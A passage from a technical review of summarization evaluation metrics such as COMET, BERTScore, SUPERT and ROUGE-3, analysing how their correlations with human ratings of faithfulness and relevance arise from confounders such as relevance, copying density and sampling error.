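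A COMET model that works better for translations doesn't necessarily work better for summaries. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared the original COMET with xCOMET, a later model that also detects individual errors, on texts in six Indian languages. For translations, xCOMET had a slightly higher correlation with ratings of adequacy, 0.286 against 0.267. For single summaries, COMET's correlations were 0.214 with faithfulness, 0.240 with focus and 0.251 with coverage, while xCOMET's were all zero or slightly negative. The articles averaged at least 2,400 tokens, far more than either model normally processes, but COMET was tested on the same articles, so length alone doesn't explain xCOMET's poor results.

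COMET's three correlations are also too close together for its scores to distinguish one fault from another. Kulkarni and colleagues then damaged human-written summaries by, for example, changing names and numbers, negating verbs, adding an off-topic sentence or removing the most informative one. Removing the most informative sentence lowered COMET's scores most, as expected of a metric that learned from translations to penalize omissions.

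Even within translation, COMET models can fail on unfamiliar text. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) tested them on 1,444 social media posts in Chinese and English, which people had rated for accuracy, cultural fit and format. The Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.212 for CometKiwi and 0.055 for xCOMET. Summaries differ from the training data even more than social media posts do, so before using a COMET model, a team would need to check it against human ratings of the team's own summaries.

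## How the order of the metrics changes between faithfulness and relevance

COMET-QE ranks above COMET on consistency but below it on relevance, and such reversals are common on SummEval. The table below compares eight metrics by their system-level Kendall's tau, with their rank on each criterion in parentheses. The figures for the two COMET models come from Krubiński and Pecina, who used the models without training them on summaries, and the rest come from Fabbri and colleagues. ROUGE-3 counts matching three-word sequences, and chrF counts matching character sequences.

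| Metric | Compares the summary with | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | Source | 0.72 (1) | 0.54 (3) |
| ROUGE-3 | References | 0.71 (2) | 0.35 (5) |
| BERTScore recall | References | 0.66 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| SUPERT | Source | 0.59 (4) | 0.24 (7) |
| chrF | References | 0.53 (5) | 0.59 (2) |
| COMET | Source and references | 0.24 (6) | 0.68 (1) |
| BERTScore F1 | References | 0.04 (7) | 0.43 (4) |
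| BERTScore precision | References | −0.19 (8) | 0.16 (8) |

A metric's rank on faithfulness is almost no help in predicting its rank on relevance. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight metrics, the two rankings agree on which metric is better in 16 and disagree in 12, so the tau between them is (16 − 12)/28, or 0.14. Even this slight agreement comes from BERTScore precision, which is last in both rankings. Without it, the rankings agree on 9 pairs and disagree on 12, for a tau of −0.14.

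### Tiny gaps in consistency decide the reversals

A metric can do better on one criterion than on the other only because the experts themselves ranked the systems differently. According to the average ratings that Fabbri and colleagues published, the experts' two rankings agree on 94 of the 136 pairs of systems and disagree on 42. (Rounding leaves one of the 42 tied on consistency, but the published taus are arithmetically possible only if it belongs with the disagreements.)

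We can work out how each metric handled the two groups of pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that a metric orders correctly on consistency, and R the number on relevance. In each of the 42 disputed pairs, the metric must match one of the experts' rankings and contradict the other, so it matches the consistency ranking in

(42 + C − R) / 2

of them. For COMET, C is 84 and R is 114, which gives 6. The other 78 of its 84 correct pairs must then be among the 94 undisputed ones.

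| Metric | Undisputed pairs correct (of 94) | Disputed pairs that match consistency (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 90 | 27 |
| chrF | 85 | 19 |
| ROUGE-3 | 83 | 33 |
| BERTScore recall | 80 | 33 |
| COMET | 78 | 6 |
| SUPERT | 75 | 33 |
| BERTScore F1 | 63 | 8 |
| BERTScore precision | 46 | 9 |

COMET-QE does best on the undisputed pairs, and BERTScore precision does no better than chance. On the disputed pairs, ROUGE-3, BERTScore recall and SUPERT mostly match the consistency ranking, while COMET and the other two versions of BERTScore mostly match the relevance ranking.

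The disputed pairs have little to do with hallucination, however. The two systems in each pair differ by at most 0.17 in average consistency rating on the five-point scale. Thirty of the 42 pairs include T5, BART or one of two versions of Pegasus, the four systems with the highest relevance ratings. BART, for example, averaged 4.94 for consistency and 4.25 for relevance, while BanditSum, an extractive system, averaged 4.99 and 3.81. A metric that ranks BanditSum above BART matches the human order for consistency but not for relevance, although neither system often states anything false.

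The experts' relevance and consistency rankings have a tau of (94 − 42)/136, or 0.38, with each other, so a metric that reproduced one ranking perfectly would have a tau of 0.38 with the other. ROUGE-3, BERTScore recall and SUPERT all fall below 0.38 on relevance, so the experts' consistency ratings would predict relevance better than any of these three metrics.

Relevance ratings may partly reflect how well a summary reads. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, measured how closely each expert's ratings on different criteria agreed. For the three experts, the tau between consistency and relevance was 0.36, 0.67 and 0.30, while the tau between coherence and relevance was 0.71, 0.65 and 0.65. Different experts' relevance ratings agreed at 0.72 to 0.79, only slightly more closely than a single expert's coherence and relevance ratings. COMET, chrF and COMET-QE,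 the top three metrics for relevance in the table, are also the top three of the eight for coherence, so their lead may reflect writing quality as well as the choice of content.

### Does the comparison text explain the order?

The order of the metrics may change because those that use the source follow faithfulness, which people judge against the source, while those that use references follow relevance, since a reference shows what a person thought important.

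COMET and COMET-QE fit this explanation well. COMET-QE, which doesn't use references, matches the consistency ranking in 21 more of the disputed pairs than COMET does. It also gets 12 more of the undisputed pairs right, so its gain on consistency doesn't simply come at the expense of relevance. SummaQA and BLANC, which Fabbri and colleagues also tested against the source, fit too. SummaQA checks whether a model can answer questions about the article from the summary, and has a tau of 0.60 with consistency and 0.22 with relevance. BLANC measures how much the summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the article, and has a tau of 0.56 with consistency and 0.26 with relevance.

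Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *SummScore*, training the same kind of model on SummEval ratings with either the source or a reference as the comparison text. Using the source raised the Spearman correlation with consistency from 0.33 to 0.45, but the correlation with relevance only from 0.62 to 0.64. The explanation would predict a drop for relevance, which didn't occur. *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences* (2022) compared four summarizers and found a statistically significant correlation with faithfulness for only one metric, a version of BARTScore, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. ROUGE was better for relevance.

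The evidence supports the second half of the explanation less well. Of the 21 metrics that Fabbri and colleagues ran without the source, 13 correlate better with consistency than with relevance. ROUGE-3, which doesn't use the article, is almost level with COMET-QE on consistency but far behind it on relevance. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the systems reword little, which favours metrics that match long sequences of words.

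BERTScore is an even clearer exception. Its precision and recall use the same references and embeddings, but recall orders 113 pairs correctly on consistency and precision only 55. Hallucination should mainly lower precision, so precision should have ordered more pairs correctly than recall.

The first half has exceptions too. In Adeola's test on SummEval, the cosine similarity between a summary and its source matched human ratings of relevance better than ratings of consistency. On a different set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, COMET-QE matched ratings of coverage better than ratings of accuracy. On XSum, Koto and colleagues found that BERTScore was no better at measuring faithfulness when it compared the summary with the whole source than with a reference.

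### A source-based metric that falls as consistency rises

The strongest counterexample is a relevance metric that uses only the source document. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) present it in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*. It scores a summary in three steps.

1. They give every sequence of three tokens in the source an importance, w, which is high if the sequence is common in this document and rare in others. They then rank the sequences by importance. A sequence with rank r gets the weight W = tanh(w/r), so the weights fall quickly down the list.
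2. They add up the weights of the sequences that appear in the summary and divide by N, the total for the source.
3. They multiply the result by a length penalty, α, because a copy of the whole document would otherwise get the highest score.

The score is

m = (α/N) Σ W, with α = 1 / (1 + exp(20·|s|/|d| − 10)),

where |s| and |d| are the lengths of the summary and the document. A summary half as long as its document loses half its score, but one a tenth as long loses less than a thousandth. The penalty therefore hardly affects summaries of ordinary length.

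These are the metric's Pearson correlations with human ratings of individual summaries. The last two collections each contain summaries by 12 systems of 18 long documents.

| Collection | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Scientific papers | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 0.15 | −0.30 |

On GovReport, the summary with the higher score would more often than not be the less faithful one. The score correlated much more strongly (−0.54) with compression, the ratio of the document's length to the summary's, so summaries that condense less tend to score higher. If those summaries also contained more errors, this could explain the negative correlation with consistency, but Gigant and colleagues don't test it.

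A metric can thus use the source to identify important content without checking whether the source supports the summary's claims about it. The nine-months summary shares most of its word sequences with the bridge story, including the name of what will close and the cost, so it would score well by this method too.

### Why SUPERT follows consistency on SummEval

SUPERT was also built for relevance, yet its tau on SummEval is 0.59 with consistency and only 0.24 with relevance. The systems' average SUPERT scores help to explain this gap. The four extractive systems score between 0.70 and 0.74, and six older abstractive systems score between 0.60 and 0.68. Among these ten systems, SUPERT orders about 39 of the 45 pairs correctly on either criterion.

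The difference must therefore come from the 91 pairs that include at least one of the other seven systems, among them T5, BART and the two versions of Pegasus. SUPERT ranks about 69 of these pairs correctly on consistency but only about 45 on relevance, which is no better than chance. These counts are approximate because the published SUPERT averages may cover more articles than the 100 with human ratings. SUPERT separated good summarizers from bad ones among the older systems, but its scores apparently did not reflect raters' preference for the content chosen by the newest systems.

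One likely reason is that SummEval's relevance ratings penalize excess information, while the Pyramid scores Gao and colleagues used to test SUPERT don't do so directly. An extractive system that copies whole sentences can include every important fact along with several trivial ones, which lowers its relevance score on SummEval but not its consistency score.

Summary length may also help explain why SUPERT correlates better with consistency than with relevance. Fabbri and colleagues found that SUPERT was one of the few metrics whose scores were more than weakly correlated with length, and suggested that it favours longer summaries. On SummEval, length alone has a tau of 0.43 with consistency and 0.16 with relevance, so SUPERT could do well on consistency without recognizing unsupported claims.

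### Sampling error with 17 systems

Some of the taus could easily be accidents of which systems Fabbri and colleagues happened to include. If a metric had no association with the human ratings, its tau over n systems would vary around zero with a standard deviation of

σ = √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

For n = 17 this is √(78/2,448), or about 0.18, which corresponds to 12 of the 136 pairs. A useless metric would have a tau between −0.35 and 0.35 about 95% of the time. SUPERT's 0.24 and BERTScore recall's 0.31 on relevance fall within that range, as does COMET's 0.24 on consistency. ROUGE-3's 0.353 on relevance is just outside it.

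Differences between metrics are even less certain, because both taus contain error. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.18 × √2, or 0.25. COMET-QE's lead of 0.49 over COMET on consistency would then be roughly two standard deviations, and COMET's lead of 0.13 on relevance roughly half of one. The errors are not independent, since both metrics are scored on the same systems and against the same human ratings, and the formula for σ assumes no association. The calculation still shows that the order of the top four metrics on consistency means very little, because they span only 0.13.

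The choice of articles also adds uncertainty. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of articles and compared the resulting system rankings. With about 100 articles, two rankings by the same automatic metric typically agreed with a tau of 0.6 to 0.8. Scoring the whole test set made the metrics' rankings nearly constant. The human rankings are harder to stabilize because people have rated only 100 articles. For relevance on SummEval and content units on REALSumm, two human rankings from different draws agreed with a tau of at most about 0.8 to 0.85.

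Metrics also differ in how much their scores vary from article to article. Xiao and colleagues found that versions of ROUGE that use longer word sequences are less reliable, and they recommend larger test sets for those versions. ROUGE-3's high rank on consistency therefore deserves more caution than the same rank would for ROUGE-1.

### The reversal disappears in single summaries

Lin and colleagues also tested existing metrics on 600 individual SummEval summaries. These are the Spearman correlations for the five metrics that also appear in the system-level table.

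| Metric | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| SUPERT | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.08 | 0.15 |

All five metrics now correlate better with human ratings of relevance than of consistency, including the three that did the opposite at system level. Their ranking is the same on both criteria. SUPERT ranks first of the five on both, whereas at system level it ranked fourth of eight on one and seventh on the other.

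The change is possible because averaging over 100 articles removes most of the variation between individual summaries and leaves the stable traits of each system, such as summary length and how closely it follows the article's wording. If one of these traits goes with slightly higher consistency ratings, a metric that responds to it can have a high system-level tau while rarely identifying which summaries contain errors. Consistency is also hard to predict for single summaries because so many have perfect or nearly perfect ratings.

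In the study by Lin and colleagues, all 18 methods, including several trained on the ratings, also had a higher Pearson correlation with relevance than with consistency. Not all summary-level tests show this pattern, since ESTIME correlated much better with consistency than with relevance on individual SummEval summaries.

These figures are more relevant than the system-level ones to a team that wants to screen individual summaries, and they are much less encouraging. ROUGE-3's correlation on consistency falls from 0.71 to 0.13. The two coefficients are of different kinds, but that alone can't explain such a large drop.

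### Different references, different winners

The reference-based metrics in the first table had 11 references for every article, while most datasets provide one. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of reference affects the ranking of systems. They drew one reference at random for each article, used these references to rank the 16 older SummEval systems, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated the tau between each pair of rankings by the same metric.

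The average tau between pairs of rankings was only 0.49 for ROUGE-1, and the lowest was −0.05. BERTScore averaged 0.68, with a minimum of 0.28. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, was the most stable, with an average of 0.79. Some versions of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

The best metric also changed with the criterion and the number of references. On individual SummEval summaries, BERTScore had the highest correlations with relevance, coherence and fluency, but METEOR and a version of ROUGE that averages over the references did better on consistency. BLEURT generally did worse than ROUGE with one reference but better with more. A ranking obtained with 11 references may therefore not apply to a team that has only one reference.

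*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that reference-based metrics had higher system-level correlations with human ratings of relevance and coherence when large language models wrote the references. The study then used BERTScore for those two qualities and a separate hallucination detector for factual consistency.

With newer summarizers, extra references may not help. Casola and colleagues collected ratings for summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres, written by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, and adding references either made no difference or lowered the correlations slightly. The systems still ranked differently on consistency and relevance. GPT-4o had the highest average for consistency (4.61) and the lowest for relevance (4.07), while Claude was first for relevance (4.26) and second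 for consistency (4.48).

The order of the metrics can change with the documents, even when the criterion stays the same. In the study by Gigant and colleagues, BERTScore's system-level Spearman correlation with relevance was 0.40 on SummEval, 0.32 on scientific papers and 0.91 on GovReport. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a prompted language model, did much better than BERTScore on SummEval (0.88) but clearly worse on GovReport (0.63).

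### No shared test of all four metrics

No published study appears to have scored the same summaries with BERTScore, SBERT, SUPERT and COMET and compared the results with separate human labels for hallucinated, missing and irrelevant content. Any comparison of the four must therefore combine results from several datasets, which differ in their summarizers, their rating instructions and how researchers calculated the correlations.

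SBERT is the hardest metric to rank because the system-level results on SummEval don't include it. In *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* (2020), SBERT similarity between 200 Korean summaries and their references had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with relevance and 0.27 with consistency. The correlation with relevance was also higher in Adeola's result, which used a different embedding model and English sources, but neither figure shows where SBERT would rank among the eight metrics.

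Some studies have separate labels but fewer metrics. Krubiński and Pecina, for example, used separate ratings of accuracy and coverage, but they didn't test SBERT or SUPERT and had no separate rating for irrelevant content.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares BERTScore with human labels for hallucination in short texts that present a hotel's highlights. In one set of labels, the percentage of hallucination had a correlation of −0.58 with BERTScore precision and −0.24 with recall. Both correlations have the right sign, since a good metric should fall as hallucination rises, and the one for precision is stronger, as its formula would suggest. In a second set of labels, annotators marked the exact words that were wrong, misleading or impossible to check. The correlation between BERTScore precision and the presence of any such error was only −0.08. How well a metric appears to detect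 hallucination can therefore depend on how people record it, even within one kind of text.

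## Whether a high correlation means that the metric detects hallucination

COMET-QE's system-level correlation of 0.72 with consistency means that the systems it scores highly also tend to get high consistency ratings. It doesn't mean that COMET-QE detects errors, because a confounder, some other property of the summaries, may raise both the metric's score and the human rating. The two would then correlate even if false statements never affected the metric's score. Relevance and copying are the two most likely confounders in summarization, and researchers have looked for both.

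### Good systems tend to be good at everything

A strong summarizer usually picks the right facts and states them correctly, while a weak one often does neither. A metric that measures only relevance will then rank the two systems correctly for consistency as well. Here are eight invented summaries, grouped by relevance rating.

| Human relevance | Metric scores | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|
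| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |

Pearson's correlation between the metric and consistency is 0.87 over all eight summaries but exactly 0 within each group. The metric would not help an editor tell which of the four more relevant summaries contain errors.

A metric meant to detect hallucination can correlate more strongly with relevance. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine separate scores for names, relations and quantities into a "hallucination index". Across 16 SummEval systems, the index has a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with relevance and only 0.25 with consistency. Katwe and colleagues emphasize a correlation of 0.66, but this is with the average of all four human ratings, of which only consistency concerns hallucination. On single summaries, the index's correlation with consistency is 0.08, compared with 0.38 for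 MiniCheck.

The index's formula helps to explain these results. It compares each summary with a reference as well as with the source, so the score falls when the summary includes source details that the reference omits, or omits details that the reference includes. The index therefore counts digressions and omissions as hallucination even when the summary is faithful to the source. The part of the index that checks relations has a correlation of 0.51 with consistency, twice that of the whole index.

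### Swapping names in the summaries

One way to test what a metric measures is to damage summaries in a known way and check whether the score falls. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) does this with SummEval, replacing people's names in a system's summaries with names of other people in the same article. In its example, the pundit Paul Merson's row with the footballer Andros Townsend becomes Roy Hodgson's row with Townsend. The software also misclassified "Tottenham" as a person, which produced "the Merson midfielder".

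They ranked the 17 systems by ROUGE-3, which correlated best with consistency among the metrics they studied. They then damaged one system's summaries at a time and checked whether that system fell below any system that had originally scored significantly lower. Only 2 of the 17 did, so ROUGE-3 mostly failed to penalize an obvious kind of hallucination, despite its tau of 0.71 with consistency.

This test is demanding because ROUGE-3 could have lowered the score of every damaged summary without changing the system's rank. Ernst and colleagues therefore checked whether people would have changed the ranking. They paired each of three damaged systems with an undamaged one that ranked at least six places lower, then had raters compare the two systems' summaries of 20 articles. The raters preferred the undamaged system in 60%, 50% and 75% of the comparisons. Ernst and colleagues conclude that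 all the damaged systems should have fallen in the ranking, but the 50% result is a tie, and three pairs are a small sample.

ROUGE-3 misses swapped names because changing a one-word name affects at most three of a summary's three-word sequences, and the score doesn't drop if those sequences didn't match a reference in the first place. Ernst and colleagues didn't repeat the test with BERTScore or SUPERT. BERTScore computed against the source article would probably have trouble too, since the substituted names all appear in it.

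### Holding relevance fixed

Ernst and colleagues suspected that relevance was the confounder. Across systems, Kendall's tau between the human ratings of relevance and consistency was 0.41. The published averages give 0.38, a difference of about two system pairs. To remove the effect of relevance, they compared only summaries with similar relevance ratings, a method they call bucketing.

1. They treat all 1,700 summaries as separate data points, because 17 system averages are too few to divide into groups.
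2. They round each summary's relevance rating to the nearest whole number, which sorts the summaries into five buckets.
3. Within each bucket, they calculate the correlation between the metric and the consistency ratings.
4. They average the five correlations, giving larger buckets more weight.
5. They compare the result with the original correlation over all the summaries and express the change as a share of the original.

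In the invented example above, this procedure would reduce the correlation from 0.87 to 0, a change of 100%. For the real metrics designed to measure relevance, the median change was 66%. When Ernst and colleagues reversed the procedure, holding consistency fixed and correlating the metrics with relevance, the median change was only 15%. They conclude that most of the correlation between these metrics and consistency is spurious.

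Holding relevance fixed changed the correlation with consistency by 52% to 63% for the three versions of BERTScore, but by only 28% for SUPERT. Holding consistency fixed changed the correlation with relevance by 15% to 22% for BERTScore and by 41% for SUPERT. SUPERT was built to measure relevance, so one would expect the opposite pattern if relevance explained its success on consistency.

The contrast between 66% and 15% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Katwe and colleagues report that 81.6% of SummEval summaries have the top consistency score, so sorting by consistency leaves most summaries in one group, and the correlations could not change much. Partial correlation, another way of removing the influence of a third variable, gave a smaller median change of 42%, against 11% in reverse. These methods may also remove some genuine correlation. The summary that says "nine months" is both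 less faithful and less complete than the good one, so a metric that detected the mistake would rightly correlate with both ratings.

Ernst and colleagues argue that a confounder found in single summaries must also be present in the system averages. Partial correlation can test how much it matters there. If M is the metric, C consistency and R relevance, then the partial tau is

τ(MC·R) = (τ(MC) − τ(MR) τ(CR)) / √((1 − τ(MR)²)(1 − τ(CR)²)).

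With τ(CR) = 0.41 and the system-level taus from SummEval, the results are as follows.

| Metric | Tau with consistency | After removing relevance |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SUPERT | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| COMET | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Relevance can account for all of COMET's small correlation with consistency, but for very little of the correlations for BERTScore, SBERT and SUPERT. These figures are rough because they cover only 17 systems, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that another property links those three metrics to the consistency ratings, most likely copying from the article. The share of a summary's three-word sequences that don't occur in the article has a tau of −0.57 with consistency, so measuring how little a system rewords the article predicts consistency about as well as SUPERT does.

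### Copying as a substitute for faithfulness

A summary that copies whole sentences will rarely contradict its source. Copying can therefore predict faithfulness well in a collection that mixes extractive and abstractive systems, even though it isn't the same thing. The usual measure of copying is density. It squares the length of each passage that the summary takes word for word from the source, adds up the squares and divides by the number of words in the summary:

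density = (1/n) Σ |f|²,

where n is the number of words and |f| the length of a copied passage. The good summary of the bridge story copies 15 words in a row, so its density is 15. In the nine-months summary, the wrong word splits the copy into passages of eight and six words, for a density of (64 + 36)/15 = 6.7. The faithful paraphrase with "decided" and "shut" gets 7.0, almost the same as the summary with the wrong number, and the bare-vote summary gets only 3.

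*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defines a spurious correlate as a property that correlates with human ratings in the usual test data but not in a carefully constructed test. The paper examines whether two trained faithfulness metrics, FactCC and DAE, rely on density as a spurious correlate. FactCC is an entailment checker trained on source sentences with artificial errors. DAE makes similar judgements about the grammatical links between pairs of words.

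On individual SummEval summaries, FactCC's correlation with human ratings was 0.36 and DAE's was 0.38. Density alone correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both metrics correlated much more strongly with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the ratings.

Durmus and colleagues then measured how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems. They repeated this among systems that reword a good deal and rarely make mistakes, defined as those with a density below 30 and an average human faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5.

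| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer model, Electra | 78% | 28% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 85% | 59% |

Part of the drop was inevitable. All the systems in the second group have high faithfulness ratings, so the differences between them are small and harder for any imperfect metric to rank. But that should only pull accuracy toward 50%, the level of guessing. FactCC and DAE, like density, fell below 50%, so they scored the less faithful system in this group higher more often than not. A dependence on copying would explain this, though the group is small and chance may have contributed.

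The last row shows Durmus and colleagues' attempt to remove the dependence. One language model reads the source and summary and passes its internal representation to two small networks, one of which predicts faithfulness and the other density. Training improves both predictions, but the signal from the density network goes back to the language model with its sign reversed. If the two errors are L(faithfulness) and L(density), the language model learns to minimize

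L(faithfulness) − λ L(density),

with λ rising gradually from 0 to 1. It therefore has to find features that help to predict faithfulness but reveal little about copying.

Adversarial training reduced the metric's correlation with density to 0.28. It also raised accuracy among the abstractive, faithful systems from 28% to 59%, and accuracy over all pairs rose as well. Even so, 59% is only a little better than guessing, and the test used the same systems in which Durmus and colleagues had found the problem.

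### How far the finding applies to embedding metrics

Durmus and colleagues didn't test BERTScore, SBERT, SUPERT or COMET, but the first three probably also give higher scores to summaries that copy more from the source. When BERTScore compared summaries with the source, its scores had a correlation of more than 0.6 with Son and colleagues' measure of copying, about as high as the correlation between FactCC and density. SUPERT scores are higher for summaries that copy from the opening of the source, and Adeola's embedding model scored near-copies containing a false fact above faithful rewrites.

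BERTScore against a reference doesn't use the source article, so copying from the article can affect the score only where the reference shares its wording. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), BERTScore, FactCC and DAE had the highest partial correlations with human judgements of factuality. This is a modest distinction, since the partial correlation was only 0.20 for FactCC and 0.14 for ROUGE-1.

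COMET-QE is harder to judge from its design. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the most extreme form of copying by submitting the whole article as its own summary. They compared its score with that of the original highlights for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, using ten more human-written summaries as references.

| Metric | Human-written summary | Copy of the article |
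|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| COMET | −0.575 | −0.584 |
| COMET-QE | 0.059 | 0.048 |

On translations, COMET-QE scored an untranslated copy of the source above a human translation. On summaries, it penalized a complete copy of the article, but only slightly, even though such a copy doesn't summarize anything. COMET's penalty was no larger. He and colleagues didn't test a partial copy, which might score differently.

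Adversarial training would also be difficult to apply to most of these metrics. COMET has a trained network, so it could be trained adversarially, as FactCC was. BERTScore and SBERT have only their embeddings to retrain, and Adeola's attempt to do so nearly eliminated the correlation with consistency.

### Planting errors in summaries

Planting errors in a summary avoids confounding because the rest of the summary stays the same. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three factual errors into human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. They compared the altered summaries with their sources. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTScore responded to errors involving names as follows:

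| Summary | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.36 |
| One error | 84.13 |
| Two errors | 83.94 |
| Three errors | 83.77 |
| Summary of an unrelated article | 78.16 |

The correlation between the number of errors and the average score is −1.00 because each additional error lowers the average by a similar amount. But three errors lower the score by only 0.59 points, less than a tenth of the drop seen with a summary of a different article. A metric's average score can therefore correlate perfectly with the number of errors even when the effect is far too small to detect errors in a single summary, where wording and length also affect the score.

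Gabriel and colleagues' second experiment, with real errors, confirms this. They marked the factual errors in 250 XSum summaries and 250 SAMSum summaries by the T5 model. The correlation between BERTScore and the errors was 0.03 on SAMSum and −0.17 on XSum, which is weak but has the right sign.

He and colleagues tried a wider range of damage on their CNN/DailyMail summaries, with ten tests of fluency and eight of consistency. The damage included switching names, nouns or verbs within a summary, negating sentences, and replacing sentences with irrelevant ones. A metric passed if its average score fell steadily as they added more damage. BERTScore, COMET and COMET-QE passed most of the tests, including those with switched names and negations. This is evidence that they respond to factual errors, but a metric can pass with a very small drop, and the test doesn't compare that drop with the effect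 of a harmless edit.

The clearest failure came from cutting words off the end of a summary, much as one would to turn the good summary into the bare-vote one. BERTScore precision rose as more text was cut. He et al. suggest that different people's summaries of the same article tend to be most alike at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the words that match least. Recall fell and so passed the test, but F1 failed because the gain in precision canceled out the loss in recall.

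A shortened summary can be entirely faithful, so a rise in precision isn't a fault in a faithfulness metric, but a rise in F1 is a fault when people use F1 as a general measure of quality. COMET-QE also failed this test, which casts doubt on whether it reliably penalizes omissions, as a translation metric should. It failed another test in which He and colleagues deleted "the", "a" and "an". COMET with references passed both tests.

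For *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave language models the abstracts of the studies combined in a medical meta-analysis and had them write its conclusion. In one version of the task, they first negated the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote false conclusions based on the negated claims. A panel of three language models, whose scores had a correlation of up to 0.81 with those of human experts, scored each conclusion against the published one on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini Flash 2.5's average score fell from 3.16 with the true abstracts to 1.01 with the negated ones, while its BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845.

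BERTScore's usual range is narrow, so a drop of 0.01 isn't quite as small as it looks. Still, the judges' ratings fell from the middle of their scale to near the bottom, while anyone comparing the two BERTScores would think the conclusions were equally good. The false conclusions were largely faithful to the altered abstracts, so this tests whether a metric detects that a text contradicts its reference. BERTScore computed against the source could give a different result.

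### Why recent summarizers are the hard case

Large language models write summaries that mostly reword the source and seldom contain gross errors. This removes two clues that helped metrics on older collections. If all the systems copy little, density can't separate the faithful ones from the rest. And if nearly every summary stays on topic, the errors left to detect are wrong numbers or misattributed statements in otherwise accurate text.

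Rewording also hides small errors in ordinary variation. In the bridge example, the wrong number lowered BERTScore precision by 0.008. Suppose harmless differences in wording give the scores a standard deviation σ, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that a random summary with the error scores below a random one without it is

Φ(0.008 / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among summaries that mostly copy, σ might be 0.003, and the metric would order 97% of such pairs correctly. If rewording raises σ to 0.02, the figure falls to 61%, although the metric responds to the error exactly as before.

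Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for this kind of difficulty in human-labeled summaries, including many by recent language models. They trained a small classifier to predict the labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier labeled it correctly and confidently, and "hard" if the classifier got it wrong, leaving out its least confident mistakes. All six faithfulness metrics they tested, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the hard summaries. Some of the hard summaries may have incorrect human labels, which would make every metric look worse, but the result fits Durmus and colleagues' finding about density.

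Ramprasad and Wallace also compared the effect of correcting an error with that of a harmless change. They used summaries that people had minimally edited to remove mistakes, and had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify the uncorrected versions. Several metrics' scores changed more after some of the harmless changes than after the corrections. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source often raised the score at least as much as fixing the mistake did. That increase can be right if faithfulness is the share of sentences without errors, since adding the bakery sentence to the nine-months summary raises that share from 0 to 1/2. An increase is harder to justify when the added words are "the document discusses", which carry no information. Adding them raised the scores of most of the specially trained metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a correction did.

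GPT-4o-mini was the only metric that consistently told corrections from harmless changes. However, when Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources that contradicted well-known facts, it sometimes relied on its training instead of the source. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the sources were accurate.

Harmless changes to summaries cause similar problems when the sources are longer. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made seven kinds of meaning-preserving edits to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They used SBERT to find the passages closest to each summary sentence, and six other metrics to judge whether those passages supported it. AlignScore's scores on the court judgments dropped sharply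 when the summaries were paraphrased, shortened or reworded with a negation. MiniCheck's scores changed least overall, but it also had trouble with negations. The study had no human ratings and used GPT-4o to make the edits, so a few of the score changes may reflect real errors in the edited summaries.

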